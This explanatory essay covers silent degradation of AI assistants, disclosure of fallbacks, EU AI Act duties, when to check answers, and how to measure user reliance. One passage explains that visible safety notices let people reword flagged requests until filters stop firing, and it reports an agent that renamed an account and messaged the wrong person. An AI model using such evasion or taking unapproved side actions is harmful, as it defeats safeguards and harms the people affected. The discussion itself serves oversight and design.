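In Claude Code, the label at least changed with the setting. In July 2026, days after launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran a test that briefly reduced how much the model reasoned. Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of core products, acknowledged the test in a post on X about heavy usage. Android Authority's *OpenAI is learning from Gemini's trouble with usage limits and easing restrictions* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the team was trying different reasoning efforts, or "juice values", especially where several agents work together, and had since restored the original value.

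OpenAI's new models were using up customers' allowances quickly, which gave it a practical reason to experiment with less reasoning to make the allowances last longer. Around the same time, it rolled out changes to make GPT-5.6 Sol use fewer tokens. PC Watch's *ChatGPTの5時間使用上限が一時撤廃。使用上限リセットも* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to share the precise effects once it had measured them, so customers would get the changes before seeing the figures.

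Customers know the setting by its label, so if "High" stands for less reasoning on Tuesday than on Monday, even a customer who checks the label is misled. Anyone evaluating the model that week would also have measured something different from the product they were going to use. Android Authority does not report how far the reasoning fell, how long the test lasted or how many people it reached, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

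OpenAI cut the model's maximum context in Codex from 372,000 tokens to 272,000, also to reduce usage. In *Context size reduction*, Sébastien objected that users could find such a basic specification only through threads on X and changes to Codex's public code. But Sébastien thought the cut itself might be sensible, because models often get worse well before their context is full, and quoted one user who had never noticed the limit.

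A reasonable argument against announcing a test while it runs is that users who know they have the lower setting may blame it for every mistake, which would make their feedback useless. OpenAI could avoid this by announcing the test without saying who has the lower setting, letting customers opt out, and afterwards marking the affected answers in each user's history. A customer using the model for payouts could opt out, and the rest could find out later which answers to recheck.

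### What disclosure costs

Readers lose some patience with every notice. In the running example, a handler who asks 40 questions a day would see about 20 notices in a five-day week if the degraded requests were scattered, and 16 of those 20 answers would be right. If each check takes ten minutes, finding one error takes 50 minutes on average among flagged answers, compared with 200 minutes among normal answers. The notice therefore makes checking four times as productive, but the handler may still feel that the warning is usually wrong.

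Some users will see far more notices than that. Anthropic tells people who use Fable for cybersecurity to expect "high fallback rates", and it doesn't currently recommend the model for professional biology research. Security engineers would benefit more from one clear statement before they choose the model than from a notice on every other answer.

Notices can also make people reject good work. A handler who reads "A less capable model wrote this" may discard an answer about opening hours, even if the fallback model gets such questions right as often as the usual one. This is another reason for the operator to test the fallback on each kind of question and drop the notice where it performs as well as the usual model.

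Notices can also make safety filters easier to evade, because someone with bad intentions can reword a flagged request until the notice disappears. This was the best argument for hiding Fable 5's restrictions on AI development from users, as Anthropic did at first. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company had disclosed the restrictions only in a 319-page safety document. When it agreed to make them visible, it apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

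WinBuzzer (2026) reports that hidden changes could distort researchers' evaluations, since they would unknowingly be testing a weakened model. It also reports that visible safeguards may be easier to probe, and may flag more harmless requests while Anthropic improves its filters. Those mistaken flags affect honest users, but they can at least see and report them.

Anthropic has since found a way to discourage probing without hiding anything. In three categories, including biology and the development of competing AI models, it charges for requests that its filters refuse, even when the model has written nothing, so someone probing the filters pays for every rewording. Anthropic charges only in categories where it rarely flags harmless work. Cybersecurity isn't one of them, so an attacker there can still probe for free until reaching the rate limit.

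On balance, there is a strong case for telling users that quality is reduced when they will act on the answer. A provider can openly refuse a dangerous request or hand it to a weaker model without revealing how its filter works. Giving a worse answer without saying so protects the filter, but honest users flagged by mistake won't know that their answer is worse.

### Change logs, fixed versions and advance notice

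Unlike a fallback, a change to the product itself may affect every answer from a certain date, so it belongs in a change log. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI used its dated notes to announce an update to GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT and the API, without changing the model's name. It described the new responses as more measured in tone and often clearer, which would not have helped an insurer decide whether to retest the model on questions about insurance policies.

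A log entry would be more useful if it listed the products and settings affected, the date the change reached each group of users, and the results on several kinds of task, including any that got worse. The dates matter more now that companies introduce changes gradually. After its difficulties in spring 2026, Anthropic promised gradual releases, longer trial periods and wider testing for any change that might reduce intelligence, and fuller explanations on X and GitHub. Gradual release limits the damage from a mistake, but two colleagues may have different versions on the same day, so a single date in the log could be wrong for one of them.

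Developers can protect themselves from some changes by *pinning* a version, or requesting one exact release of a model instead of whatever the provider currently recommends. They can also name up to three fallback models that they have already tested. If they don't, Anthropic picks the fallback and may change its recommendation later. An operator who has measured 80% on one fallback should name it, because otherwise a different model may be used and the figure in the notice may no longer apply.

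Pinning a model keeps its weights the same but little else. The server faults of August 2025 would have affected a pinned model as much as any other. Pinning also doesn't stop a developer's colleagues from changing the instructions or the effort level. Such changes caused the problems in Claude Code, where the models stayed the same.

Providers also retire pinned versions. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on a pre-announced date, 13 February 2026, but left its API unchanged at that point. Advance notice is useful mainly because it gives an operator time to run the old and new models on the same tasks. Detecting a three-point drop could take about 700 tasks on each model, and people have to mark the answers. Once the old model is gone, the operator can compare the new one only with the old model's saved answers.

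### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes part of this a legal duty, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI for screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance. An assistant that helps an insurer's staff look up policy terms is probably not high-risk.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also cover the known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The instructions are for the *deployer*, the Act's term for the operator.

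If the running example were a high-risk system, reporting only the 93.5% figure would arguably fall short, because the provider knows that accuracy drops to 80% when the fallback model answers, and the operator should be able to read that in the instructions. But neither article requires an alert when the fallback takes over, and Article 15 mentions backup plans as a way to make a system robust. Article 14, on human oversight, comes closer, because the people in charge must be able to monitor the system and notice when it performs unexpectedly. A regulator could reasonably question whether they can do that without being told which model is answering.

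The duties may also fall on a company that thinks of itself as a customer. An insurer that adapts a general-purpose assistant to price health cover can become the provider of a high-risk system under the Act. The insurer would then have to state the system's accuracy, including how far that accuracy falls under conditions that only the assistant's maker can see.

As adopted, the Act applied these rules from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the first date to as late as December 2027 and the second to as late as August 2028. Companies should check the current text of the Act before relying on these dates.

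## Deciding when to accept, check, delay or refuse an answer

Someone who knows that an assistant is in a degraded state can accept its answer, check it, wait until the system is back to normal, or discard the answer and do the work by hand. The best choice depends on how often answers are wrong, how much harm an error would do, how much effort a check takes, and how likely the check is to catch an error.

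### When a check is worth its cost

Let $e$ be the share of answers that are wrong, $k$ the share of wrong answers that a check catches, $L$ the cost of an error that gets through, and $c$ the cost of a check. Accepting an answer costs $eL$ on average. Checking it costs $c$, plus $(1-k)eL$ for the errors that the check misses. Checking is therefore cheaper when

$$e \times k \times L > c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad e > \frac{c}{kL}.$$

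Suppose that an error costs the insurer €200, a check costs €10 of a claims handler's time, and a check catches 80% of errors. Checking then saves money when more than 10 / (0.8 × 200) = 6.25% of answers are wrong. In the running example, 5% are wrong in the normal state and 20% in the degraded state, so the handler should accept answers in the normal state and check them in the degraded state. A handler who can't see the state knows only the average error rate of 6.5%, which is just high enough to justify checking every answer.

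| Policy, per 1,000 answers | Checks | Cost of checks | Errors that get through | Cost of errors | Total per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | €0 | 65 | €13,000 | €13.00 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | €10,000 | 13 | €2,600 | €12.60 |
| Check degraded answers, with a perfect signal | 100 | €1,000 | 49 | €9,800 | €10.80 |
| Check flagged answers, with an imperfect signal | 170 | €1,700 | 48.6 | €9,720 | €11.42 |

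With a perfect signal, the checks catch 16 of the 20 errors in the degraded state, but the 45 errors in the normal state go unchecked. The imperfect signal is the detector from the earlier false-alarm example, which flags 80% of degraded answers and 10% of normal ones. The 170 answers it flags contain 20.5 errors (16 from the degraded state and 4.5 from the normal state), and the checks catch 16.4 of them.

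A signal's value is the amount it saves compared with the best policy without it, which here is checking every answer, at an average cost of €12.60 per answer. The perfect signal saves €1.80 per answer. The imperfect one saves €1.18, about two thirds as much, even though more than half of its flags are false alarms. If 40 handlers each ask 40 questions a day, the imperfect signal saves about €1,900 a day.

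A signal has value only if it changes what people do. If an error cost €1,000, the threshold would be 1.25%, so the handlers should check every answer in both states. If it cost €50, the threshold would be 25%, so they should never check. A perfect signal saves money only when an error costs between €62.50 and €250, and the imperfect signal only when it costs between about €104 and €233.

### Quick checks, thorough checks and starting again

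People can also vary how carefully they check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this with a formula in which extra effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. In a simple version of the formula, $s$ units of effort catch a share $1 - 1/(1+2s)$ of the errors. If a unit costs €5, two units cost €10 and catch 80% of the errors, as in the example above.

With this formula, the cheapest plan is to spend €2.50 on each normal answer, which catches half of the errors, and €7.50 on each degraded answer, which catches three quarters. The average cost falls to

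$$0.9 \times (2.50 + 0.025 \times 200) + 0.1 \times (7.50 + 0.05 \times 200) = 8.50.$$

Checking every answer briefly and the degraded ones for longer therefore beats all four policies in the table. But a brief check is much less useful if a handler has to spend five minutes finding the right policy document before they can catch any errors.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, add the option of rejecting an answer without checking it. They assume that an easily computed automatic score estimates the chance that the answer is right, and that a more resource-intensive check determines whether it is. If the score is well calibrated, the best policy accepts answers that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and checks the rest.

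Suppose that a perfect check costs €10, accepting a wrong answer costs €200, and rejecting a right one costs €30. The handler should accept an answer unchecked if its chance of being right is above 95%, because at 95% the expected cost of accepting it is €10, the same as a check. They should reject it unchecked if that chance is below 33%, because a one-third risk of wasting €30 also has an expected cost of €10. In the running example, the chance of a right answer never falls below 80% in either state, so the state alone never justifies rejecting an answer unchecked. The handler would also need a signal that the answer is almost certainly wrong, such as a citation of a clause the policy doesn't contain.

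Kiyani and colleagues also designed an algorithm that adjusts both thresholds as results come in. It checks a small random share of the answers it would otherwise accept, because without those checks nobody would notice if the accepted answers got worse. An operator can do the same by hand.

### Errors in long agent tasks

An AI agent may take dozens of steps before anyone sees a result. If every step has to succeed and each does so with probability $p$, a task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. A 50-step task succeeds 61% of the time when each step is 99% reliable, and 22% of the time when each is 97% reliable. If ten of the steps are 97% reliable and the other 40 are 99% reliable, it succeeds 49% of the time. With the insurer's costs, the chance of failure passes the 6.25% threshold at the seventh step when each step is 99% reliable, and at the third when each is 97% reliable.

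This calculation assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent, and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a similar model fits data from 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, collected by the organisation METR. The agents' success rates fell with task length roughly as if they had a constant chance of failing in each minute a person would need for the task. On this model, an agent that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person one day succeeds a quarter of the time at tasks that take two. Ord cautions that the pattern may not hold for other kinds of task.

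One mistake can also make the next more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation, models that answered without thinking first made more errors later, while those that thought first were unaffected. Reducing an agent's reasoning might therefore do more harm over a long task than a test of single steps suggests, although the experiment compared thinking with no thinking, not high effort with low.

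Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, recommend using the simple formula as a baseline. An agent that gets 80% of repairs right when each is tested separately should complete all four repairs in a set 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If it completes only 10% of sets, something besides the ordinary accumulation of errors is causing failures. They cite a benchmark in which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) also treats independent errors as a baseline rather than a law, and reports that long runs tend either to go well or to fail badly.

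A check partway through a long task can make success much more likely. If each step of a 50-step task has a 97% chance of success, a reviewer who catches and fixes 80% of failures after step 25 raises the task's success rate from 22% to 42%. Checks are most valuable just before the agent does something that is hard to undo. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which only two of 98 actions changed anything outside the agent's own workspace. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Asking someone to approve those two actions would have taken far less work than reviewing all 98.

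### What users can do

A user who doesn't know the system's state can compare the cost of an error with the cost of a check. For a check that catches 80% of errors, the running example gives these rules:

- In the normal state, check if an error would cost more than 25 times as much as the check.
- In the degraded state, check if it would cost more than about six times as much.
- If the state is unknown, check if it would cost more than about 19 times as much.

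If a check takes ten minutes, the last rule means checking any answer that would take more than about three hours to put right if it were wrong. A user who has some reason, such as a very long conversation, to suspect a degraded state should use a multiple lower than 19.

If the cause is low effort, rerunning the question at a higher effort level may be better than checking the answer. If a rerun costs €1 and raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 95%, the expected cost is 1 + 0.05 × 200 = €11, compared with €18 for checking the original answer. Hallie suggests looking at the prompt first, because more effort won't make up for a document that the user forgot to attach. Hallie then suggests raising the effort if the model skipped a file or didn't run the tests, and choosing a more capable model if it had everything it needed and still failed despite clear effort.

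Asking the same model again at the same setting is a much weaker test, because a model can repeat its mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer a *self-consistent error* if the model gives it again in all 15 further attempts. If a user asks twice while the system is in the degraded state and gets the same answer, that answer may still be wrong.

- If the two attempts were independent, and two wrong answers matched a third of the time, the answer would now have a 98% chance of being right.
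- If the model repeats a right answer 95% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time, the chance rises only from 80% to 86%.

At 86%, the handler should still check. A second answer that differs from the first is more informative, since in the second case it lowers the first answer's chance of being right to 33%.

Models from different companies tend to make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically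 correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

A larger model can still be a useful checker. In *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), having a larger model verify answers was generally better value than having the original model do it, though the larger model brought no clear benefit for its cost on medical questions. For anything expensive, the user should check a source that doesn't depend on a model, such as the policy document.

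### Time pressure on the people who check

A surge in demand can degrade the system and rush its users at the same time. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had 316 people use sets of rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. Some saw an AI's recommendation before they answered. When that recommendation was wrong or not the best choice, these participants gave the same answer as the AI in 41% of cases without a timer and 59% with one.

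In an earlier experiment, the same 159 people worked both with and without a timer, and the increase could have been due to chance. One reason may be that people who used the timer first kept hurrying after it was removed. Staff could similarly keep making hasty checks after a busy period ends.

The effect of time pressure on experts is less clear. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The AI led them to abandon a correct judgment in about 7% of cases, with or without a ten-second countdown. Those mistaken estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but there were only 19 such cases in each condition. Rosbach, Ammeling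 and colleagues (2026) analysed the same experiment more fully in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They found that more experienced staff relied less on the AI, and noted that earlier studies had conflicting results on whether time pressure increases reliance.

Pressure can also make people worse at the task itself. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy fell from 90.4% under low time pressure to 83.7% under high time pressure, mostly because people missed more of the items they were looking for.

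If a handler rushes and catches only 50% of errors instead of 80%, the threshold for checking rises from 6.25% to 10%. Checking is still worthwhile in the degraded state, but the average cost of each checked answer rises from €18 to €30.

People who check an AI's answers can also reject correct ones. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested 129 people who knew that their face recognition aid was 92.3% accurate. Participants using the aid were only 78.9% accurate, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. They followed the aid more often when they had less time to see the faces. They did not accept significantly more of its errors, but the aid made only two errors at each level of time pressure.

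To allow for this, let $b$ be the share of right answers that a check turns into wrong ones. A check then pays only if

$$e \times k \times L > c + (1-e) \times b \times L.$$

With the insurer's costs, a $b$ of 1% raises the threshold from 6.25% to 7.4%, and a $b$ of 5% raises it to 11.8%. Even at a $b$ of 1%, handlers who can't see the state should no longer check every answer. An operator can measure $k$ and $b$ by mixing answers already known to be right or wrong into the handlers' normal work.

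### What operators can do under load

When the usual model can't keep up with requests, an operator can queue them, refuse them, answer with a labelled fallback, or hand them to a person. In the degraded state of the running example, accepting an answer costs €40 on average and checking it costs €18. An answer from the normal system costs €10 plus the cost of the delay, so the operator should queue a request if the delay costs less than €8. That limit rises to €20 if rushed handlers catch only half of the errors, and to €30 if nobody can check answers.

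| Request | Cost of an error | Can it wait? | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office opening hours | Low | Either | Answer with the fallback and label it |
| Draft of a payout decision | High | Until the afternoon | Queue it for the usual model |
| Cover for an operation tomorrow | High | No | Hand it to a person |
| The same question at night, with no staff on duty | High | No | Refuse, and give an emergency number |

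Queues can grow quickly. The company in the earlier example has ten servers, which can answer 100 requests a second with its large model, but it receives 160 a second at a peak. If the peak lasts ten minutes and the company queues the excess, 36,000 requests are waiting at the end. If demand then falls to 80 a second, clearing the queue takes another half hour. If the company instead switches two servers to the small model during the peak, the large model can still answer 80 requests a second. As long as no more than half of the requests are high-stakes, the large model can answer all of those and nobody has to wait. The operator has to mark the high-stakes requests so that the provider can identify them.

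People have limited time to check answers. If each check takes ten minutes, a handler who asks five questions an hour would spend 50 minutes of that hour checking them all. They should start with the answers where a check is likely to prevent the most harm, usually those where an error would do the most damage.

An AI adviser can refuse some requests without making people ignore its other advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people each made eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. Some participants were told that the adviser would give advice only when it was likely to help, and it then withheld advice twice. Participants who rated their own financial skills highly followed 53% of the adviser's later recommendations if it had withheld advice, compared with 38% if it always advised. For everyone else,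 the figures were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the advice was always sound and the refusals were random, the experiment tests how people react to refusals, not whether refusing the right questions improves decisions.

People find it hard to set aside an AI's answer, even a labelled one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people were much less willing to withhold judgment when they had AI advice, even when accuracy earned them money. For the most serious questions, an operator may do better to hide the fallback's answer until the handler has written down their own. In Swaroop and colleagues' timed experiment, people who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation followed 44% of its poor recommendations, compared with 59% for those who saw the recommendation first. Answering first took 14 seconds longer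 per question.

Questions can be handed to people only if there are enough staff to answer them. If staff had to answer a tenth of the insurer's 1,600 daily questions without the assistant, at 25 minutes each, the work would take about 67 hours, more than eight people could do in a working day. If only a tenth of those 160 questions were high-stakes, one person could handle the high-stakes ones.

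Those people also need to stay in practice. The insurer could have each handler answer one question a day without the assistant, sometimes during a busy hour, and then compare that answer with the assistant's. Forty handlers would produce 200 comparisons a week, which would also serve as the random checks that Kiyani and colleagues' method requires. One question a day is a guess, and the insurer should raise the number if the unaided answers get slower or worse.

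### Unknown costs and correlated errors

Few organisations know what an error costs them, but a rough range may be enough. If the insurer thinks an error costs between €100 and €1,000, handlers should check answers given in the degraded state at either figure. In the normal state, checking pays only if an error costs more than €250, so a better estimate would be useful there.

The average cost of an error can also mislead when a few mistakes are very expensive. If 99 errors in 100 cost €50 each and the other costs €15,000, the average is about €200. Checking every answer that has more than a 6.25% chance of being wrong would then waste time on the cheap errors and miss some of the expensive ones. The insurer should estimate the cost of an error for each type of question and check any answer that could lead to a €15,000 mistake, even in the normal state.

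The model also treats each error as a separate event, but a single fault can produce the same wrong answer for hundreds of customers. The average cost per error may then be far more than €200, for instance if a regulator steps in. Automated checks may also miss the fault. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models acting as judges, even at high effort, repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automated judge.

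When several answers share the same error, an early human check is worth more than the formula's estimate. If a wrong answer about one exclusion would go to 20 customers, catching it the first time saves up to €4,000 instead of €200. Handlers should therefore check a few answers of each common type as soon as a degraded state begins, including types they would normally accept.

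## Testing whether users rely on the system less when it is worse

An insurer that labels degraded answers and tells its claims handlers to check them still has to find out whether they do. It can count how often handlers accept wrong answers and right ones, with and without the label, both when the assistant is working normally and when it is degraded. Asking handlers how much they trust the assistant takes less work, but their responses can be misleading.

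### What a trust questionnaire misses

People can report that something is wrong with an assistant and still follow it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five reasoning questions with an AI. In one experiment, the AI argued for the right answer in the first four conversations with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the participant felt sure of. Among people who never learned the correct answers, those whose AI had been wrong rated it as more deceptive, yet it still talked 48% of them out of their correct answer. The figure was 38% for those whose AI had been right, and the difference could be due to chance.

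Behaviour can also change while trust scores stay about the same. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with an AI's help. When the AI highlighted the words behind its answer, people who had started with the wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one 39% of the time, compared with 30% without the highlighting. Average trust was 4.40 out of 7 with the highlighting and 4.45 without it.

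Trust scores partly predict how much people rely on an AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between people's scores and how often they followed the AI, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), trust in the AI's competence was the only kind of trust that predicted reliance. Convenience also affects reliance. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted AI's accuracy but used it heavily, one of them because nobody else was available at two in the morning.

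An operator who wants a questionnaire anyway can use the three-item trust scale in *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026). Scores changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, but the review warns that no score can establish good judgment by itself. It might be more useful to ask "Out of 100 answers with this label, how many do you think are right?", because the insurer can compare the reply with the 80 correct answers per 100 it has measured.

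### Counting the answers people accept

An answer counts as accepted if the handler uses it unchanged, with or without checking it first. The operator needs two figures for each state:

$$\text{wrong answers accepted} = \frac{\text{wrong answers the person accepts}}{\text{all wrong answers}}, \qquad \text{right answers accepted} = \frac{\text{right answers the person accepts}}{\text{all right answers}}$$

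When the system is in its degraded state, the rate at which users accept wrong answers should fall, while the rate at which they accept right answers should stay high. A single overall acceptance rate would combine the two, and most of a drop in it could come from users rejecting right answers.

Neither figure shows whether the assistant misled anyone, because a handler might have made the same mistake alone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore record the person's own answer before showing the AI's. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) covers cases where the person is initially wrong and the AI is right, and *relative self-reliance* (RSR) covers cases where the person is initially right and the AI is wrong.

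$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{times the person switches to the AI's right answer}}{\text{times the person starts wrong and the AI is right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{times the person keeps their own right answer}}{\text{times the person starts right and the AI is wrong}}$$

Suppose handlers answer 100 yes-or-no questions about cover while the assistant is degraded, and would get 75 right on their own. The assistant gets 20 questions wrong, and the handlers start with the right answer on 15 of those. It gets the other 80 right, and the handlers start with the wrong answer on 20 of those. When the handlers and the assistant agree, the handlers keep their answer.

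| | No signal | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 17 of 20 (85%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Right answers accepted | 78 of 80 (98%) | 75 of 80 (94%) |
| RSR | 3 of 15 (20%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| RAIR | 18 of 20 (90%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Final answers right | 81 of 100 | 81 of 100 |

The signal doubled RSR but didn't reduce total errors, because the handlers avoided three errors and made three new ones. They had become more willing to trust their own judgment, but no better at knowing when they should. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Both columns pass that test, since the pair scores 81 in each and the two alone score 80 and 75. The test therefore wouldn't show that the signal had failed to reduce errors.

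The opposite trade-off also occurs in real experiments. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR and lowered RSR, so people followed the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues similarly found that people who trusted the AI more accepted more of its useful corrections but also gave up more of their own right answers.

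RAIR and RSR leave out the five questions that both the handler and the assistant got wrong. An older method counts such cases as over-reliance, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies (Raees and Papangelis, 2026). The insurer should probably include them when it wants to know how many errors reach customers, and leave them out when it wants to know whether the assistant is misleading its staff.

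Recording a first answer changes what people do next. In Swaroop and colleagues' timed experiment, people who answered first followed fewer poor recommendations, so handlers tested this way may look more careful than they are at work. Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the first answers from people who answered the same questions without AI. The insurer could also measure RAIR and RSR in a separate exercise and use the two acceptance figures for its main test.

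### A test with two factors

The main test compares normal and degraded answers, each with and without the signal, in four groups. The table shows two possible results for the share of wrong answers that users accept.

| State | No signal | Signal: reliance follows the state | Signal: more caution everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 85% | 85% | 70% |
| Degraded | 85% | 70% | 70% |

An insurer that tested only degraded answers would see a fall from 85% to 70% in both cases and could not tell them apart. To distinguish them, it would need to compare the signal's effect in the degraded state with its effect in the normal state. Statisticians call the difference between these effects the *interaction*. It is 15 points if reliance follows the state and zero if handlers have only become more cautious.

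The comparison between the two states also needs a group without the signal. Degraded answers may contain more obvious mistakes, such as text that stops midway, and handlers would then reject more of those answers even without the signal. The group without it shows how much of the difference comes from the mistakes themselves.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows that an overall score for appropriate reliance can easily mislead. Adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of cases in which people relied on it appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. When most advice is right, anything that makes people follow it more often tends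 to raise the score.

The insurer has to assign the signal at random, but it can let the state vary naturally. If the assistant is usually degraded at busy times, comparing states will also capture the effect of hurry. Within each state, though, handlers with and without the signal are equally busy, so the difference between them is still due to the signal.

Handlers in the test should get no more feedback than they get at work. When Jones and colleagues told people the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that was always wrong persuaded only 21% of them in the fifth conversation, while one that was always right persuaded 67%. Immediate feedback could therefore make a weak signal look effective. Testing the insurer's own staff also helps, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

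### How many answers the test needs

Only wrong answers count towards the share of wrong answers accepted, so this test needs far more material than a test of the model's accuracy. Detecting a fall from 85% to 70%, at 5% significance and 80% power, takes

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{0.85 \times 0.15 + 0.70 \times 0.30}{0.15^2} \approx 118$$

wrong answers in each arm, that is, with the signal and without it. One degraded answer in five is wrong, so each arm needs about 590 degraded answers. One normal answer in 20 is wrong, so it also needs about 2,360 normal ones.

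Testing the interaction takes more wrong answers, because it combines the uncertainty of four groups instead of two. If the true pattern is the one where reliance follows the state, each group needs about 207 wrong answers. To get that many, each arm needs 1,035 degraded and 4,140 normal answers. The insurer gets about 160 degraded answers a day, so both arms would reach 1,035 in about 13 working days, and people would then have to mark all the degraded and normal answers.

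These figures treat every answer as independent, but some people check almost everything and others almost nothing. If each person contributes $m$ wrong answers, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the variation that lies between people. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, found a value of about 0.2 for how often users questioned a chatbot's answers. They measured differences between conversations, not people, so this is only a rough guide.

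With 40 people per arm and six wrong answers each, the factor is 2. The simple comparison in the degraded state then needs about 240 wrong answers per arm, or 1,200 degraded answers. With only 20 people per arm, no number of answers would be enough, because answers from 20 people can never be equivalent to more than 20 / 0.2 = 100 independent answers. The insurer has only 40 handlers, so it can't split them into two arms. It could instead switch the signal on and off for each handler on randomly chosen days and compare each handler's days with and without it. But someone who saw the label on Monday may still be wary on Tuesday, when it is off.

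A test on saved questions can use fewer answers if more of them are wrong. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was right 86% of the time, but they chose reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. People who notice so many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work, so the insurer should confirm the result on ordinary traffic.

### Objections to trust scores and to calibrated trust

Ding and colleagues' chatbot software treated the gap between a trust score and a trustworthiness score as the error to correct, but they now recommend against this. They took the system's starting score, 0.925, from a general knowledge benchmark, and the users' starting scores, which averaged 0.658, from a questionnaire. All 15 sessions therefore began in "under-trust" before anyone had asked a question.

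Ding and colleagues had also set the software to react to smaller gaps in legal tasks than in other tasks, because mistakes there seemed most serious. It still reacted least often in legal tasks, on 64% of steps compared with 82% in financial tasks, because the gaps were smaller. A gap also doesn't show which of the two scores is wrong. They want future versions to keep the evidence behind each score.

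Their criticism applies less to comparisons between figures in the same units, such as the share of answers a handler expects to be right in the degraded state and the share that are right. Correlations are a weaker alternative. Wischnewski and colleagues describe trust sensitivity, a measure of how far a person's trust moves when reliability changes. A handler whose trust fell from 95% to 30% in the degraded state would score as very sensitive, but would badly underestimate a system that is still right 80% of the time.

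Benk and Sokol think calibrated trust suits only well-defined problems. They add that an assistant can change what a person wants during the conversation, and with it the standard for judging its answers. They also point out that relying on an AI is only one way to handle uncertainty. Someone can instead follow a rule or take a small step and see what happens. A test that records only whether people accepted the answer can't show whether they considered those options.

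Benk and Sokol argue that defining the costs and choices precisely, as decision theory does, works only once the decision problem is settled. The formula for when a check is worth its cost has the same limit, so it can't help a handler decide whether to settle a disputed claim. Benk and Sokol propose judging how people reach a decision instead, but admit that this is hard because people tend to judge a choice by its outcome. For disputed claims, the insurer could at least test whether handlers catch factual errors in the assistant's advice.

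The insurer should also write down what it wants handlers to do with each type of question before it looks at the acceptance figures. Where errors do little enough harm, handlers are right to accept degraded answers unchecked, and finding no change in their behaviour would be a good result.

### Measuring reliance from logs

Logs show what people do in ordinary work, over months and at little cost. Biswas and Lin used a language model to sort 489,283 exchanges with public chatbots by what the user wrote next. When the chatbot said something checkable, users asked for evidence or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the sampled labels for these replies, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

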